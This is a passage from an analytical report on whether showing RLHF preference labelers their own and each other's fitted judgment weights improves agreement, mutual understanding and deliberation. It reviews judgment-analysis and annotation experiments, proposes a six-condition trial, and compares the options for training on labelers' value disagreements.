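It is also unclear why McCarthy's participants moved. Brehmer found in 1971 that people who aren't told the right answers may compromise, since this reduces the conflict and nobody can see any loss of accuracy. Mere politeness is an unlikely explanation because participants also made judgments in private, but a person can adopt a middle position for convenience and keep it when alone. McCarthy changed several parts of the standard procedure at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. All the opposing policies were also linear, a limitation that McCarthy stressed. Labelers who like detail only up to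 a point have nonlinear policies, which they may find harder to explain to each other.

Discussion helps more when people are trained in how to do it. In Alexander's 1979 experiment, some pairs first learned techniques such as "region of validity", which means stating the conditions under which the other person would be right. These pairs reduced their conflict more than untrained pairs did.

In Holzworth's 1983 experiment, participants learned different policies and then judged cases together in pairs. Partway through, some pairs got a mediator, whose knowledge either fitted the task or didn't. According to Dhami and Olsson, the mediators had no effect on agreement, policy similarity or the joint judgments. Agreement rose over the course of the experiment, but policy similarity and the judges' consistency did not.

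Agreement depends on policy similarity and each person's consistency, yet it can rise without a detectable rise in either. One explanation is that similarity and consistency both rose, but by amounts too small to detect separately. If policy similarity goes from 0.70 to 0.73 and each person's consistency from 0.80 to 0.83, the correlation between their judgments goes from 0.45 to 0.50. Another explanation is that the partners began to respond alike to something the fitted policies left out.

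### Weights compared with ratings alone

Sengupta and Te'eni ran the cleanest test of whether the display itself increases agreement. Before the job-applicant ratings described in the previous section, each student rated 60 practice applicants, seeing an invented expert committee's rating after each one. The three members of each group learned from different committees without knowing it. For example, one committee gave work experience a weight of 0.8 and the other two cues 0.1 each, while another gave education the 0.8. After this 10-to-20-minute training, group members' judgments correlated with each other at only about 0.39.

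In the next four blocks, members no longer received the right answers. They could look at each other's ratings and revise their own as often as they liked, then met at one computer to talk and agree on a group rating for each applicant. The 15 groups that didn't see the weights did all of this too.

The last two columns below show estimated correlations between the members' own judgments, calculated by multiplying the average policy similarity by the square of the average consistency. The estimates leave out any agreement that the fitted policies don't capture.

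| Block | Consistency, weights shown | Consistency, ratings only | Policy similarity, weights shown | Policy similarity, ratings only | Estimated agreement, weights shown | Estimated agreement, ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

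Policies converged in both conditions. In the comparison groups, similarity rose by 0.24 between the first block and the last, while the groups that saw the weights finished only 0.04 higher. In the second block, the comparison groups showed the pattern Brehmer described, in which policies moved closer while consistency fell. Their estimated agreement in that block was slightly lower than right after training, but they then recovered, which Brehmer's pairs mostly did not.

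The groups that saw the weights did not have this dip. By the last block, their estimated agreement was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the comparison groups. If the comparison groups had kept their policy similarity of 0.91 but reached a consistency of 0.94, their agreement would have been 0.80, closing about four-fifths of the gap. So the display seems to have increased agreement mainly by helping people apply their existing policies more consistently. For preference labels, correlations of 0.66 and 0.84 would mean that two labelers make the same choice on about 73% and 82% of pairs, respectively.

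In this experiment, feedback had no statistically significant effect on policy similarity. Dhami and Olsson don't report a separate test of whether judgments agreed more with feedback than without it, so they are slightly inaccurate when they write in their main text that feedback did not increase agreement.

### Did the weights bring the policies closer?

Averaged over the four blocks, policy similarity was about 0.05 higher in the groups that saw the weights. Sengupta and Te'eni report a p-value of 0.21 for this difference, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if the display had no effect. This is weak evidence for or against an effect. Given the variation between groups that their test implies, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.14.

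However, the standard deviations printed beside the averages don't quite match the significance test. They are between 0.04 and 0.07, while the test implies a spread between groups of about 0.12. If the printed figures were right, the same advantage would be nearly three standard errors from zero and clearly significant. The figures for consistency don't have this problem.

Even a significant gap might not mean that the policies had converged further, because inconsistent people look less similar than they are. Each fitted policy comes from only ten ratings, so it contains some noise, and more when the person is less consistent. If two members shared exactly the same policy and made independent errors, their fitted policies would correlate at about 0.96 with a true consistency of 0.94, but at about 0.90 with a true consistency of 0.85. This difference of 0.06 is larger than the gap of 0.04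 that the experiment found in the last block, so better consistency could account for the whole gap.

The gain in consistency is also open to question. Members could raise their scores by copying ratings off the screen, as the previous section explained, and those who saw the weights worked longer. They went through their ratings 3.5 times per block at 176 seconds each time, or about ten minutes in total, while the others went through them 1.9 times at 136 seconds, or about four minutes. Extra time alone may not explain the result, because in the comparison groups the most consistent members hadn't revised significantly more often than the least consistent ones. But that analysis compared only five people with five others, so it is weak evidence.

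The experiment's main limitation for preference labeling is that the students' differences came from a quarter of an hour spent learning what a fictional committee liked. They had no reason to care whether education counted for 0.8 or 0.1, and each probably thought their own committee's view was correct. Their differences were therefore weakly held beliefs rather than preferences. Someone who has preferred short answers for twenty years is unlikely to reach a similarity of 0.91 with a colleague after they rate 40 job applicants together.

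### One's own weights or everyone's

Harmon and Rohrbaugh (1990), in *Social judgment analysis and small group decision making*, studied differences that people already had. They fitted a policy to each participant and put the participants in groups of three to six. Members saw everyone's policy in some groups, saw only their own in others, and got no cognitive feedback in the rest. Each group then settled on a common policy, and then its members judged cases individually again.

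Dhami and Olsson report no detectable difference between members who saw their own policy and members who got no feedback, so they combined the two groups. Members who saw everybody's policies agreed more with each other afterwards than members of the combined group did.

This is the best evidence that showing people each other's weights increases agreement. It also suggests that showing Ana and Ben only their own private profiles would do little to help them agree, which makes sense because a private profile contains no information about the other person.

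The other results make it harder to say why sharing the policies had this effect. The task had right answers, and the groups that shared their policies made group judgments that were no more accurate than those of the other groups, but their members made more accurate individual judgments, according to Dhami and Olsson. When people's judgments become more accurate, they also agree more with each other, even if nobody compromises. If two people's judgments each correlate at 0.6 with the right answer and their errors are independent, their judgments correlate at 0.36 with each other. If both improve to 0.7, the correlation between them rises to 0.49.

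Some of the extra agreement in Harmon and Rohrbaugh's experiment may therefore have come from learning the task. Such learning couldn't help Ana and Ben agree on how long a correct answer should be, but it might help on a question of fact, where one labeler could notice a cue worth checking in the other's weights.

The shared feedback didn't make members more supportive of the group's policy or more satisfied with the process. They also didn't find the process more difficult or more enjoyable. So there is no sign that they resented having their weights shown, though paid labelers may be more wary, since a company could use the weights to judge their work.

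### Feedback as part of a larger procedure

Other experiments tested feedback together with changes to the way the group worked. Harmon's 1998 study assigned groups of three to five people in intense conflict to make decisions either conventionally or through policy modeling, a procedure in which members build an explicit joint policy. It also varied whether they communicated face to face or by audio link. The groups that used policy modeling agreed more. Dhami and Olsson attribute this to the structure the procedure imposed on the discussion rather than to the computer-generated feedback. The audio link made members more satisfied but had no effect on agreement.

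If that explanation is right, a developer may be able to get much of the benefit without fitting any weights, by asking labelers to agree on how much accuracy should count against brevity before they argue about particular responses. That would take an hour of their time, whereas fitting reliable individual weights can take hundreds of labels from each person.

In 1999, Bose and Paradice put together groups of three people, chosen because their judgments differed. The groups met without any aid, with basic meeting software, or with software that added cognitive feedback and a formal method for weighing several criteria. The basic software made no difference to agreement. Groups with the fuller version agreed more than those with the basic one, and their members were more consistent and more confident in the decision. But these groups received the feedback and the formal method together, so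 either could have caused the improvement.

Reagan-Cirincione's 1994 study combined even more steps. Participants stated their weights, made judgments, saw feedback on those judgments and revised their weights. The researcher then formed groups of four or five from people whose revised weights differed. With the help of a facilitator and a computer analyst, each group looked at everyone's weights and agreed on a common policy. The group then judged cases, received feedback on its judgments and revised the policy.

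These groups made more accurate judgments than their best individual member, which is unusual. Averaging the members' revised weights produced a policy that was less accurate than the best member, and the feedback that people received alone, before they met, hadn't improved their accuracy. The discussion must have added something, but every group went through the full procedure, so the study can't show whether displaying the weights was necessary. The study also provides little evidence about agreement, because the procedure required each group to agree on one policy.

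Earlier work on groups was less encouraging. In 1979 Rohrbaugh compared this approach with the Delphi technique, in which people give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise. Dhami and Olsson report that Joseph McGrath cited Rohrbaugh's study in an influential 1984 book on small groups, where he concluded that cognitive feedback is not very effective at improving group judgment. McGrath also complained that most of the research used groups of only two. The later experiments do more to address his complaint about group size than his doubts about effectiveness.

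The reenacted strike at Dow Chemical, which Balke, Hammond and Meyer described in 1973, is the only study here that involved negotiators. Dhami and Olsson cite it as evidence that feedback can reduce conflict faster. That is useful when two sides have to sign a contract, but labelers may not benefit much from reaching the same position sooner. The two sides of a strike also have opposing interests, so a negotiator may accept a contract without changing any view about what a good contract would contain.

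### What each experiment can show

The table covers the experiments for which enough detail is known to judge the comparison.

| Study | Right answer? | Origin of the differences | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy (1977) | No | Natural | No feedback tested; change over time | Similarity and consistency both rose through discussion |
| Holzworth (1983) | Yes | Trained | Pairs without a mediator | Mediators had no effect; agreement rose over time, similarity and consistency didn't |
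| Harmon and Rohrbaugh (1990) | Yes | Natural | Own policy only, or no feedback | More agreement when everyone saw all policies; unclear whether similarity or consistency caused it |
| Sengupta and Te'eni (1993) | Only in training | Trained | The others' ratings, without weights | Consistency rose; similarity rose with or without the weights |
| Reagan-Cirincione (1994) | Yes | Natural | Best member, and averaged weights | Group accuracy rose; agreement was part of the procedure |
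| Harmon (1998) | No accuracy result | Natural | Conventional discussion | More agreement, probably because of the structure |
| Bose and Paradice (1999) | No accuracy result | Natural | No aid, or basic software | Agreement and consistency both rose with the full package |

No experiment combines the three conditions that matter most for value disagreements between labelers: differences that arose naturally, no right answer, and a comparison that isolates the effect of showing the weights. McCarthy's experiment lacks that comparison, Sengupta and Te'eni's lacks natural differences, and Harmon and Rohrbaugh's had a right answer that people could learn.

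Sharing weights probably increases agreement somewhat, with much of the increase coming from people applying their policies more consistently. Discussion seems to make people's policies more similar whether or not anyone displays them, and it is unclear whether displaying them adds to this effect. The case for a real effect of display would be stronger if Harmon and Rohrbaugh's gain in agreement came from policy similarity, and weaker if it came from accuracy.

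A developer could settle the question with a fairly simple experiment. Labelers with known differences would discuss the same disputed pairs in small groups for the same length of time. One third of the groups would only talk, another third would also see how each member had chosen, and the last third would also see the fitted weights. Everyone would then judge new pairs in private, with some pairs repeated, so the developer could separately measure how similar the labelers' judgments were and how consistent each labeler was.

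If groups vary as much as Sengupta and Te'eni's significance test implies, detecting a 0.05 increase in policy similarity from showing policies with 80% power would take about 90 groups of three in each condition, or some 800 people in all. A team of 40 labelers could reveal only a much larger effect. If a developer tries profiles with a small team and sees no convergence, that doesn't show that the profiles failed. If the labelers converge a lot, the cause may be how much they talked to each other rather than the profiles.

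### Why agreement is a poor measure when values differ

When a question has a right answer, a developer can check whether people who agree more are also right more often. Agreement is then a convenient but unreliable sign of progress. In a 1977 experiment by Cosier and Rose, participants saw the predictions of a simulated second person. In the early trials, participants whose views conflicted more with the simulated person's made smaller errors. In 1982, Rose and two other colleagues found that the benefit depended on the task and the form of the conflict. Disagreement therefore doesn't always help, but removing it can discard information.

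Agreement can also change for reasons unrelated to the merits of anyone's view. In 1978, Gillis and Moss studied patients taking one of two combinations of psychiatric drugs. Pairs on one combination agreed more and had more similar policies than pairs on the other, but they were no better at predicting each other's judgments.

On a question of values, there is no correct answer to check the agreement against. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users have Ana's priorities and half have Ben's, and that accuracy and brevity are uncorrelated. The pooled reward model fitted to the two labelers' original choices matches each kind of user on about 83% of pairs. If Ana and Ben then look at each other's profiles and settle on equal weights, their agreement rises from 66% to 100%. But a reward model trained on their new labels still matches each kind of user on about 83% of pairs, because the pooled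 model already gave equal weight to accuracy and brevity.

If Ben instead adopts Ana's weights entirely, the labelers also agree on every pair. The new reward model then matches users like Ana every time and users like Ben on only 66% of pairs, which again averages 83%. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell whether Ana and Ben compromised or one of them gave way, perhaps because the other was more senior or more stubborn. The average user doesn't get a better model in either case. The developer has also lost the evidence that users like Ben exist, and the reward model will now make confident predictions on pairs that divide its users evenly.

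Agreement is still a reasonable goal when the developer has to apply one standard to everyone. If the guidelines say that a response must never give a fatal dose, labelers who interpret that rule differently should come to agree on what it means. In that case, the developer has already made the value judgment and is measuring how well labelers follow it.

The most reliable benefit of feedback is better consistency, but this can raise or lower agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben keep their opposite priorities, but seeing their profiles helps both raise their consistency from 0.70 to 0.95. Whether they then agree more or less often depends on the pairs they judge.

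| Pairs judged | Same choice at a consistency of 0.70 | Same choice at a consistency of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and brevity uncorrelated | 57% | 64% |
| The more accurate response is usually longer (correlation of −0.8) | 42% | 34% |

On the uncorrelated pairs, the two labelers' policies usually favor the same response, so they agree more when they make fewer errors. On the other pairs, their policies usually favor different responses, and agreement falls because some of it came from mistakes. A developer who tested profiles on those pairs and looked only at the agreement rate would conclude that the profiles had made the labeling worse, even though both labelers were now expressing their priorities more accurately. The developer should therefore report policy similarity and consistency separately, and decide before the test which one the profiles are meant to change.

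## Whether showing policies improves understanding and deliberation

Ana and Ben may never agree on how long a good answer should be, and a developer may not need them to, but they could still benefit from seeing each other's policies. Ana might learn to predict Ben's choices. They might argue about how much length should count instead of arguing over each response. They might find a trade that gives each of them what matters most, or Ben might accept a guideline he opposed because he understands the case for it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) similarly describes learning other people's preferences and underlying interests as one way deliberation improves understanding.

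Researchers have studied each of these outcomes, usually in one or two small experiments and apparently never by showing preference labelers their fitted policies.

### Predicting a colleague's choices

Judgment analysts test understanding by asking one person to predict another's judgments, then comparing the predictions with the actual judgments. Ana can predict many of Ben's choices correctly by assuming that he judges as she does, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that she understands him. Suppose they have their usual opposite priorities and Ben repeats 80% of his choices.

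| Correlation between the cues | Ben's choices predicted if Ana assumes he shares her weights | Predicted if Ana knows his weights exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 81% | 86% |
| 0 | 64% | 86% |
| −0.8 | 34% | 86% |

The weights don't predict Ben's lapses, so nobody can score above 86% using them alone. In the top row, Ana scores 81% without knowing anything about Ben. A useful test therefore needs many pairs on which the two policies conflict, mixed with pairs on which they agree so that Ana can't succeed by always predicting the opposite of her own choice.

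According to Dhami and Olsson, participants in McCarthy's 1977 experiment predicted each other's judgments well without being shown any weights. They initially assumed that their policies were similar, and this assumption became more accurate as they talked because their policies converged. If Ana and Ben both settle on equal weights, Ana can predict 86% of Ben's new choices from her own preferences. To test whether she understands his original view, the researcher would have to ask her to predict choices he made in private before they met.

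Alexander's 1979 experiment shows that people can agree more without understanding each other better. The pairs trained in communication techniques reduced their conflict more than the other pairs, but did no better on the test of interpersonal understanding. A developer who saw only the agreement scores might have assumed that the training had helped people understand each other.

In the review, only Dhir and Markman (1984) showed people a partner's weights and then tested how well they predicted the partner's policy. They studied one married couple, who chose the cues themselves. Each spouse estimated their own weights and their partner's, judged a set of cases, saw both fitted policies, revised their own weights and judged new cases. Afterwards, the husband was better at predicting his wife's policy, but she was worse at predicting his.

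With one couple, this could easily be chance, but the procedure may also have caused it. Both spouses revised their weights after seeing the feedback, so if the husband changed his mind more than his wife did, what she had just learned about him was out of date. Labelers who study each other's profiles could have the same problem, because each profile describes how a labeler judged before seeing the profiles.

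### Interests and trades

Better evidence comes from research on negotiation. In *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation* (Thompson and DeHarpport, 1994), pairs of people completed four bargaining tasks. After each task, some participants were told in full what their opponent had wanted, some learned only what the opponent had ended up with, and some were told nothing. Those who were told what their opponent had wanted came to judge their opponents' interests more accurately and reached better joint agreements in later tasks. Those who learned only the outcomes did not improve in either respect.

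Learning how an opponent fared in a deal is a bit like learning which responses Ben chose, while getting a diagnosis of the opponent's interests is closer to learning Ben's weights. The comparison is inexact because a long series of labels reveals more about Ben than one bargaining result would, and a developer can supply only estimates of what he wants, with wide margins of error, rather than a complete diagnosis. Still, the experiment gives some reason to expect labelers to learn more from each other's policies than from each other's labels.

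People reach better joint agreements when they find trades. Suppose Ana and Ben have to write guidelines for medical answers and for casual chat, and each divides ten points between the two to show how much they care about each. Ana, who wants more detail in medical answers, gives them 8 points and chat 2. Ben, who wants shorter responses everywhere, gives medical answers 3 points and chat 7. If they split the difference on both guidelines, each gets about half of what they want, or 5 points. If they write the medical guideline Ana's way and the chat guideline Ben's way, Ana gets 8 points and Ben gets 7.

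Negotiation researchers call this logrolling, and it depends on information that an ordinary profile leaves out. Ana could see on a chart that Ben gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and still not know that he cares about it mainly in chat. The developer would need to fit Ben's weights separately for each kind of request, which takes more labels, or ask him which guideline matters more to him.

Trades, unlike compromises, work only if the parties rank the issues differently. If Ana and Ben both care most about medical answers, diagnosing their interests will show them that they have a real conflict there, which is useful to know but gives them nothing to trade.

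### Talking about weights instead of cases

In Sengupta and Te'eni's hiring experiment, an experimenter watched groups settle their joint ratings and noted whether members first agreed on how much weight to give each cue or went straight to the ratings. Groups that saw everyone's weights were significantly more likely to discuss weights first, and groups that didn't see them were significantly more likely to discuss only ratings.

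Twelve of the 15 groups with feedback adopted an explicit rule at some point, nine of them in the first block, compared with seven of the 15 groups without feedback. The printed table lists nine groups without feedback as having no rule, which would make 16 groups in that condition, but the reported test statistic fits eight. The p-value was 0.058, but Fisher's exact test, which suits samples this small better, gives about 0.13. The difference in explicit rules is therefore suggestive at most, and weaker evidence than the results on what the groups discussed first.

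People are likely to talk about weights when they are shown a screen full of them. The experimenter was also in the room and could presumably tell which groups had the display, although the notes matched the members' own accounts fairly well (86% raw agreement). Still, the groups could have ignored the charts, and at least 12 of the 15 in each block referred to them.

There is a good argument for discussing weights rather than verdicts on individual pairs of responses, since an agreed weight applies to thousands of pairs. Discussing weights also keeps people from defending a particular choice just because they have already announced it. But Ana and Ben could agree that accuracy should count twice as much as brevity and still mean different things by "accuracy". They would discover this only by applying the rule to real responses. Wu recommends that labelers state explicit criteria before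 committing to a choice, but didn't test the idea. It would be sensible to start with the weights and then try them on a few disputed cases.

### Accepting a decision one opposed

After the last block, Sengupta and Te'eni asked each student to rate ten more applicants alone. They measured how far the policy behind these ratings was from the group's policy, and called this gap post-decisional conflict. The gap was smaller in groups that had combined weights instead of ratings (a correlation of −0.45) and in groups that had formed and followed an explicit rule (−0.40).

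These correlations don't show that rules made people accept the group's decision. The researchers didn't assign groups to adopt a rule, and members who already agreed would have found it easier to write one. The researchers also don't report whether the gap was smaller in the groups that saw the weights.

The measure has another problem for questions of value, because it counts someone as accepting a decision only if they have adopted the group's policy as their own. Ben could think that a guideline requires too much detail, say so when asked, and still apply it conscientiously because the team decided fairly. The measure would count him as in conflict, but for a developer he is the ideal colleague, since he follows the standard without hiding his preference.

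Researchers who asked participants directly about acceptance have found little sign of a benefit. Sharing policies didn't increase support for the group's policy in Harmon and Rohrbaugh's experiment, and building an explicit joint policy didn't make groups more satisfied in Harmon's 1998 study. In Bose and Paradice's experiment, however, members who had both feedback and a formal decision method felt more positive about the group's judgment and how it was reached. As with their agreement results, either the feedback or the method could have been responsible.

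### When data labelers discuss their disagreements

The most informative study of deliberation among labelers is *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018). Its two tasks differ from preference labeling but raise similar problems. Some of the 316 workers, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, decided whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others followed a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

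Workers labeled ten items alone and highlighted the words that supported their answers. The system then put them in groups of three with one dissenter on each disputed item. Group members exchanged written arguments under pseudonyms in two rounds, then gave their final answers privately. They could also answer "irresolvable" rather than pretend to be persuaded.

Discussion made answers more accurate on the 25 sentences about people and places that had known answers. In two comparison conditions, workers either only reconsidered their answers or saw who agreed and disagreed with them but couldn't talk. Neither condition produced a detectable improvement, although with only 24 and 26 workers, a small one could have gone undetected. Seeing the votes helped significantly less than discussion. This fits Thompson and DeHarpport's finding that people learn little from outcomes alone.

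The results on which disagreements people could settle are more relevant to preference labels. The workers chose reasons for each disagreement from a list, and three of these reasons made a settlement less likely. In the fitted model, the odds of settling a disagreement fell by about half for each member of a three-person group who called the case subjective. They fell by about 40% for each member who said that people defined the category differently or that the text contained contradictory evidence.

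The workers gave these reasons after the discussion, when they already knew how it had gone, and people who have just failed to persuade each other may decide that the matter was subjective all along. A developer who wanted to send only resolvable cases to discussion would have to test the predicted reasons, which the researchers collected beforehand. Disagreements in the sarcasm task were more common overall, but they were no less likely to be settled after controlling for the stated reasons.

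Workers also had trouble predicting where others would disagree. On the sentences about people and places, they distinguished disputed items from agreed ones with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On sarcasm, they did no better than guessing. If that holds for preference labels, Ana may not know which of her choices Ben would dispute, so she would learn something new from seeing their conflicting pairs, even without an explanation of the conflict.

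Groups that started with a two-to-one majority ended with the majority's answer about half the time, which Schaekermann and colleagues take as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink. This evidence is limited because the other half includes both groups in which the minority prevailed and groups that never agreed, so it doesn't show how often a lone dissenter persuaded anyone. The pay also rewarded unanimity, since workers expected a 50-cent bonus for each disputed item on which the whole group gave the expert answer.

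The researchers expected balanced discussion to help, but groups were less likely to settle a case when members contributed equally. Perhaps in one-sided discussions, one person had often spotted the decisive detail. The cases these groups settled were also more likely to be settled correctly, which makes it hard to attribute their agreement to one domineering member. On a value question, a developer has no right answer to help tell these two explanations apart.

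Schaekermann and colleagues also describe earlier work by Liu and others on a tool similar to those built by judgment analysts. It showed where people disagreed across several decision criteria. Participants' positions moved closer together after they saw it, for reasons ranging from real agreement to appeasement. So when people converge after seeing their differences, better understanding is only one possible explanation.

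Later projects have used discussion to produce something other than a final label. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), labelers who disagreed met in groups of two or three, and each group wrote a guideline for the next people to do the task. They wrote five new guidelines for judging toxic comments and six for judging whether words are similar. A guideline lets people who weren't in a discussion use its result, but it also means that everyone is told to follow one small group's compromise.

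*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that labeling hate speech collaboratively increased annotators' understanding of each other's perspectives. Asking annotators to predict each other's labels would be a good way to check this kind of claim, because people can feel that they understand a colleague without being able to predict their choices.

### Common ground and visible differences

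Some AI systems for group deliberation aim to find a statement everyone can support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the best-known of these, the Habermas Machine, on political questions such as lowering the voting age. Participants write their opinions privately. A language model drafts candidate group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. Using these predicted rankings, the system simulates an election and returns the winning statement, which it then revises in response to participants' criticisms.

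Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups that used the system were also less divided afterwards, while groups that only exchanged views were not. So avoiding direct confrontation may make it easier to find common ground. But participants never see what the others wrote or how they would rank the statements, so they may learn what the group can accept without learning what any other member wants.

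The system does predict each person's preferences, and these predictions serve much the same purpose as a fitted policy. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest showing participants these predictions so that they can correct them. That would be close to the feedback described here, though they propose it as a check on fairness and haven't tested whether it helps people understand each other.

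*Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, a platform where people vote on short statements and a program groups those who vote alike. The resulting map shows where the groups agree and where they differ. If a developer has to publish one guideline on medical warnings, the Habermas Machine is useful because it produces a statement that most labelers endorse. The Pol.is map is more useful while the developer is still deciding whether one guideline can serve everyone.

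Designing deliberation around agreement also faces an objection in principle. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, didn't hold that discussion should be steered toward consensus. The objection applies more strongly to preference labels than to many political decisions, because a developer can often record that its labelers disagree, while a council eventually has to pass a law or not.

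### The missing trial

No published study appears to have shown preference labelers their own fitted policies, or each other's, and measured the effect. The closest is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which did nearly the opposite. It taught people a preset rule for comparing two paths through a task, so that their choices would fit the assumptions of a training algorithm. It taught one group to prefer the path with the higher score so far, and another to prefer the path with the higher possible final score.

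Afterwards, people in the first group on average rated how often they had agreed with their rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the second group. The first group still rated the explanations 5.8 for helpfulness, not far below the second group's 6.4. People can apparently find an explanation helpful without agreeing with the rule it explains.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gives developers a reason not to replace the labelers in the trial with language models to save money. The researchers gave language models the labels that two experts had assigned separately and had the models simulate the experts' discussion. The simulations reproduced only about half of the joint decisions the experts had reached after talking, and telling the models to adopt the experts' personas didn't help. When the models labeled the data themselves, their answers depended more on which model was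 used than on which expert it was imitating.

### A trial with six conditions

In a trial with people, each labeler would first judge about 220 response pairs alone and state their priorities. Under the earlier assumptions about sample size, that is enough to distinguish someone like Ana from someone like Ben. The developer would then form teams of two people with clearly different fitted policies and randomly assign each team to one of six conditions. Every team would discuss the same disputed pairs for the same length of time.

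| Condition | What the team gets | Compare with | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | The response pairs only | – | Baseline |
| Others' labels | The partner's choices | No feedback | Do choices alone help? |
| Own policy | Each member's own weights, shown privately | No feedback | Does self-knowledge help? |
| Shared policies | The partner's choices and both sets of weights | Others' labels | Do weights add anything to choices? |
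| Sham policies | The same display, with a stranger's weights in place of the partner's | Shared policies | Does the information have to be true? |
| Structured discussion | No display, but members must first discuss how much each cue should count and when the other would be right | Shared policies | Is it worth fitting weights at all? |

Partners in the sham condition might notice that the weights don't match the choices on the screen. The researchers should record whether they do, because a labeler who can't tell that a policy is a stranger's probably isn't learning much from a real one.

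To test understanding, the developer would have each labeler predict 60 choices that their partner made before the session, on response pairs the two haven't discussed. The two policies would conflict on half of these pairs. The developer could pay a small bonus for correct predictions but should never pay for agreement.

To measure what teams talk about, coders who don't know each team's condition would read the transcripts, with any mention of the display removed. They would count how often members proposed a weight, gave a reason or argued for a verdict on a single pair.

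*Trades.* Before the session, each labeler would privately divide 100 points among four kinds of request, based on how much they care about the guideline for each. The team would then write all four guidelines. Its score would be the share of the available points that its two members together secured, which rewards teams that discover they care about different things.

Testing whether labelers accept a decision requires one that somebody opposed. If partners still disagree about a fifth guideline after ten minutes, a coin toss would decide between their proposals. The labeler who lost would then judge 30 new pairs twice, first by the chosen guideline and then by personal preference. If they apply the guideline correctly but report the same preferences as before, they have accepted the decision without coming to agree with it. Paid labelers may comply because it is their job, so the developer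 should also ask them anonymously whether they want to reopen the decision.

The sample size depends mostly on the prediction test. If labelers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and partners' scores correlate at 0.3, detecting a five-point difference between two conditions with 80% power would take 41 teams per condition. Correcting for the five comparisons in the table raises this to 61 teams per condition, or 732 labelers in total. Schaekermann and colleagues excluded 26% of their groups, mostly because workers dropped out between stages, so the developer should recruit about 990 labelers.

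Lambert gives a price of a dollar or more per label, so the first stage alone would cost over $200,000. The developer can still use those labels for training, whatever the trial's result, because they are ordinary preference data. A smaller company could run only the shared-policies and structured-discussion conditions, with 164 labelers plus spares. That would test whether fitting weights is better than a well-organized conversation, but not whether either is better than doing nothing.

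A month later, the labelers would predict new choices by the same partner, apply the disputed guideline again and rejudge some of their original pairs, all without the display. Some of their choices will have changed in every condition. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses again after only three days, with no feedback in between, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The developer should therefore compare each group with the no-feedback condition, not with its own earlier choices.

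If labelers understand each other better right after the session but not at the retest a month later, showing the profiles once isn't enough, and the developer should display the weights whenever the team discusses a disputed guideline.

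## Using exposed disagreements in training

A developer can know that Ana and Ben have different priorities and still not know which responses to reward. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. The long response explains that air scatters short wavelengths of light more than long ones, and that the sky doesn't look violet because sunlight contains less violet than blue and our eyes are less sensitive to it. The short response correctly says that air scatters blue light more than red, but doesn't explain why the sky isn't violet. The long response scores one standard deviation higher on accuracy and 1.5 lower on brevity. Ana's weighted sum is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5, so she prefers the long response. Ben's is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −1.0, so he prefers the short one.

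Five labelers judge this pair, three with Ana's weights and two with Ben's. The right response for the developer depends on why the labelers disagree and whether every user has to get the same answer.

| Cause of the disagreement | Choice | Response selected |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Rewrite the guidelines | Whichever the new wording calls for |
| Different beliefs | Check the facts and have the labelers judge again | Whichever they prefer once they know the facts |
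| Stable values, same answer for everyone | Vote over the responses | Long, by three votes to two |
| Stable values, same answer for everyone | Average the labelers' weights | Short, by 0.1 |
| Stable values, same answer for everyone | Fit a reward model to each group and protect the worst-off group | Depends on where each group's scores start |
| Stable values, answers can differ | Adapt to the user | Long for Ana, short for Ben |
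| Stable values, several defensible answers | Present several views | Short, with an offer of the long one |

### Rewriting the guidelines

Perhaps the labelers disagreed only because the guidelines didn't specify who was asking, and some of them pictured a physics student while others pictured a child. The developer can add a sentence such as "Answer casual questions in a line or two, and offer more detail." Labelers who follow it will all choose the short response. This takes little work, it works for new labelers too, and outsiders can read the guideline and criticize it. But if the labelers' values differ, their new labels will no longer show the difference.

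Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested written guidance while building a dataset of 40 million preference pairs. For each pair, language models noted the task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and which qualities a user would want, and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. The same annotators then labeled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels made without guidance raised it to 71.4, labels made with guidance to 72.1, and labels made with guidance and tools such as search engines to 74.2.

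The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.7-point advantage of written guidance could be mostly chance. The further 2.1-point gain from a protocol that required annotators to look up facts is more convincing. This supports checking facts when labelers disagree about them, since averaging a correct belief with a mistaken one would only make the reward model favor accurate responses less strongly.

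The team also noticed that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. It helped to write a preference specification for each pair beforehand, describing what the user wants, so that a label for "a child wants a quick answer" no longer conflicts with one for "a student wants the full explanation". Liu, Zeng and colleagues give no numbers for these observations and call them under-studied, so the observations justify running the experiment but can't yet be relied on.

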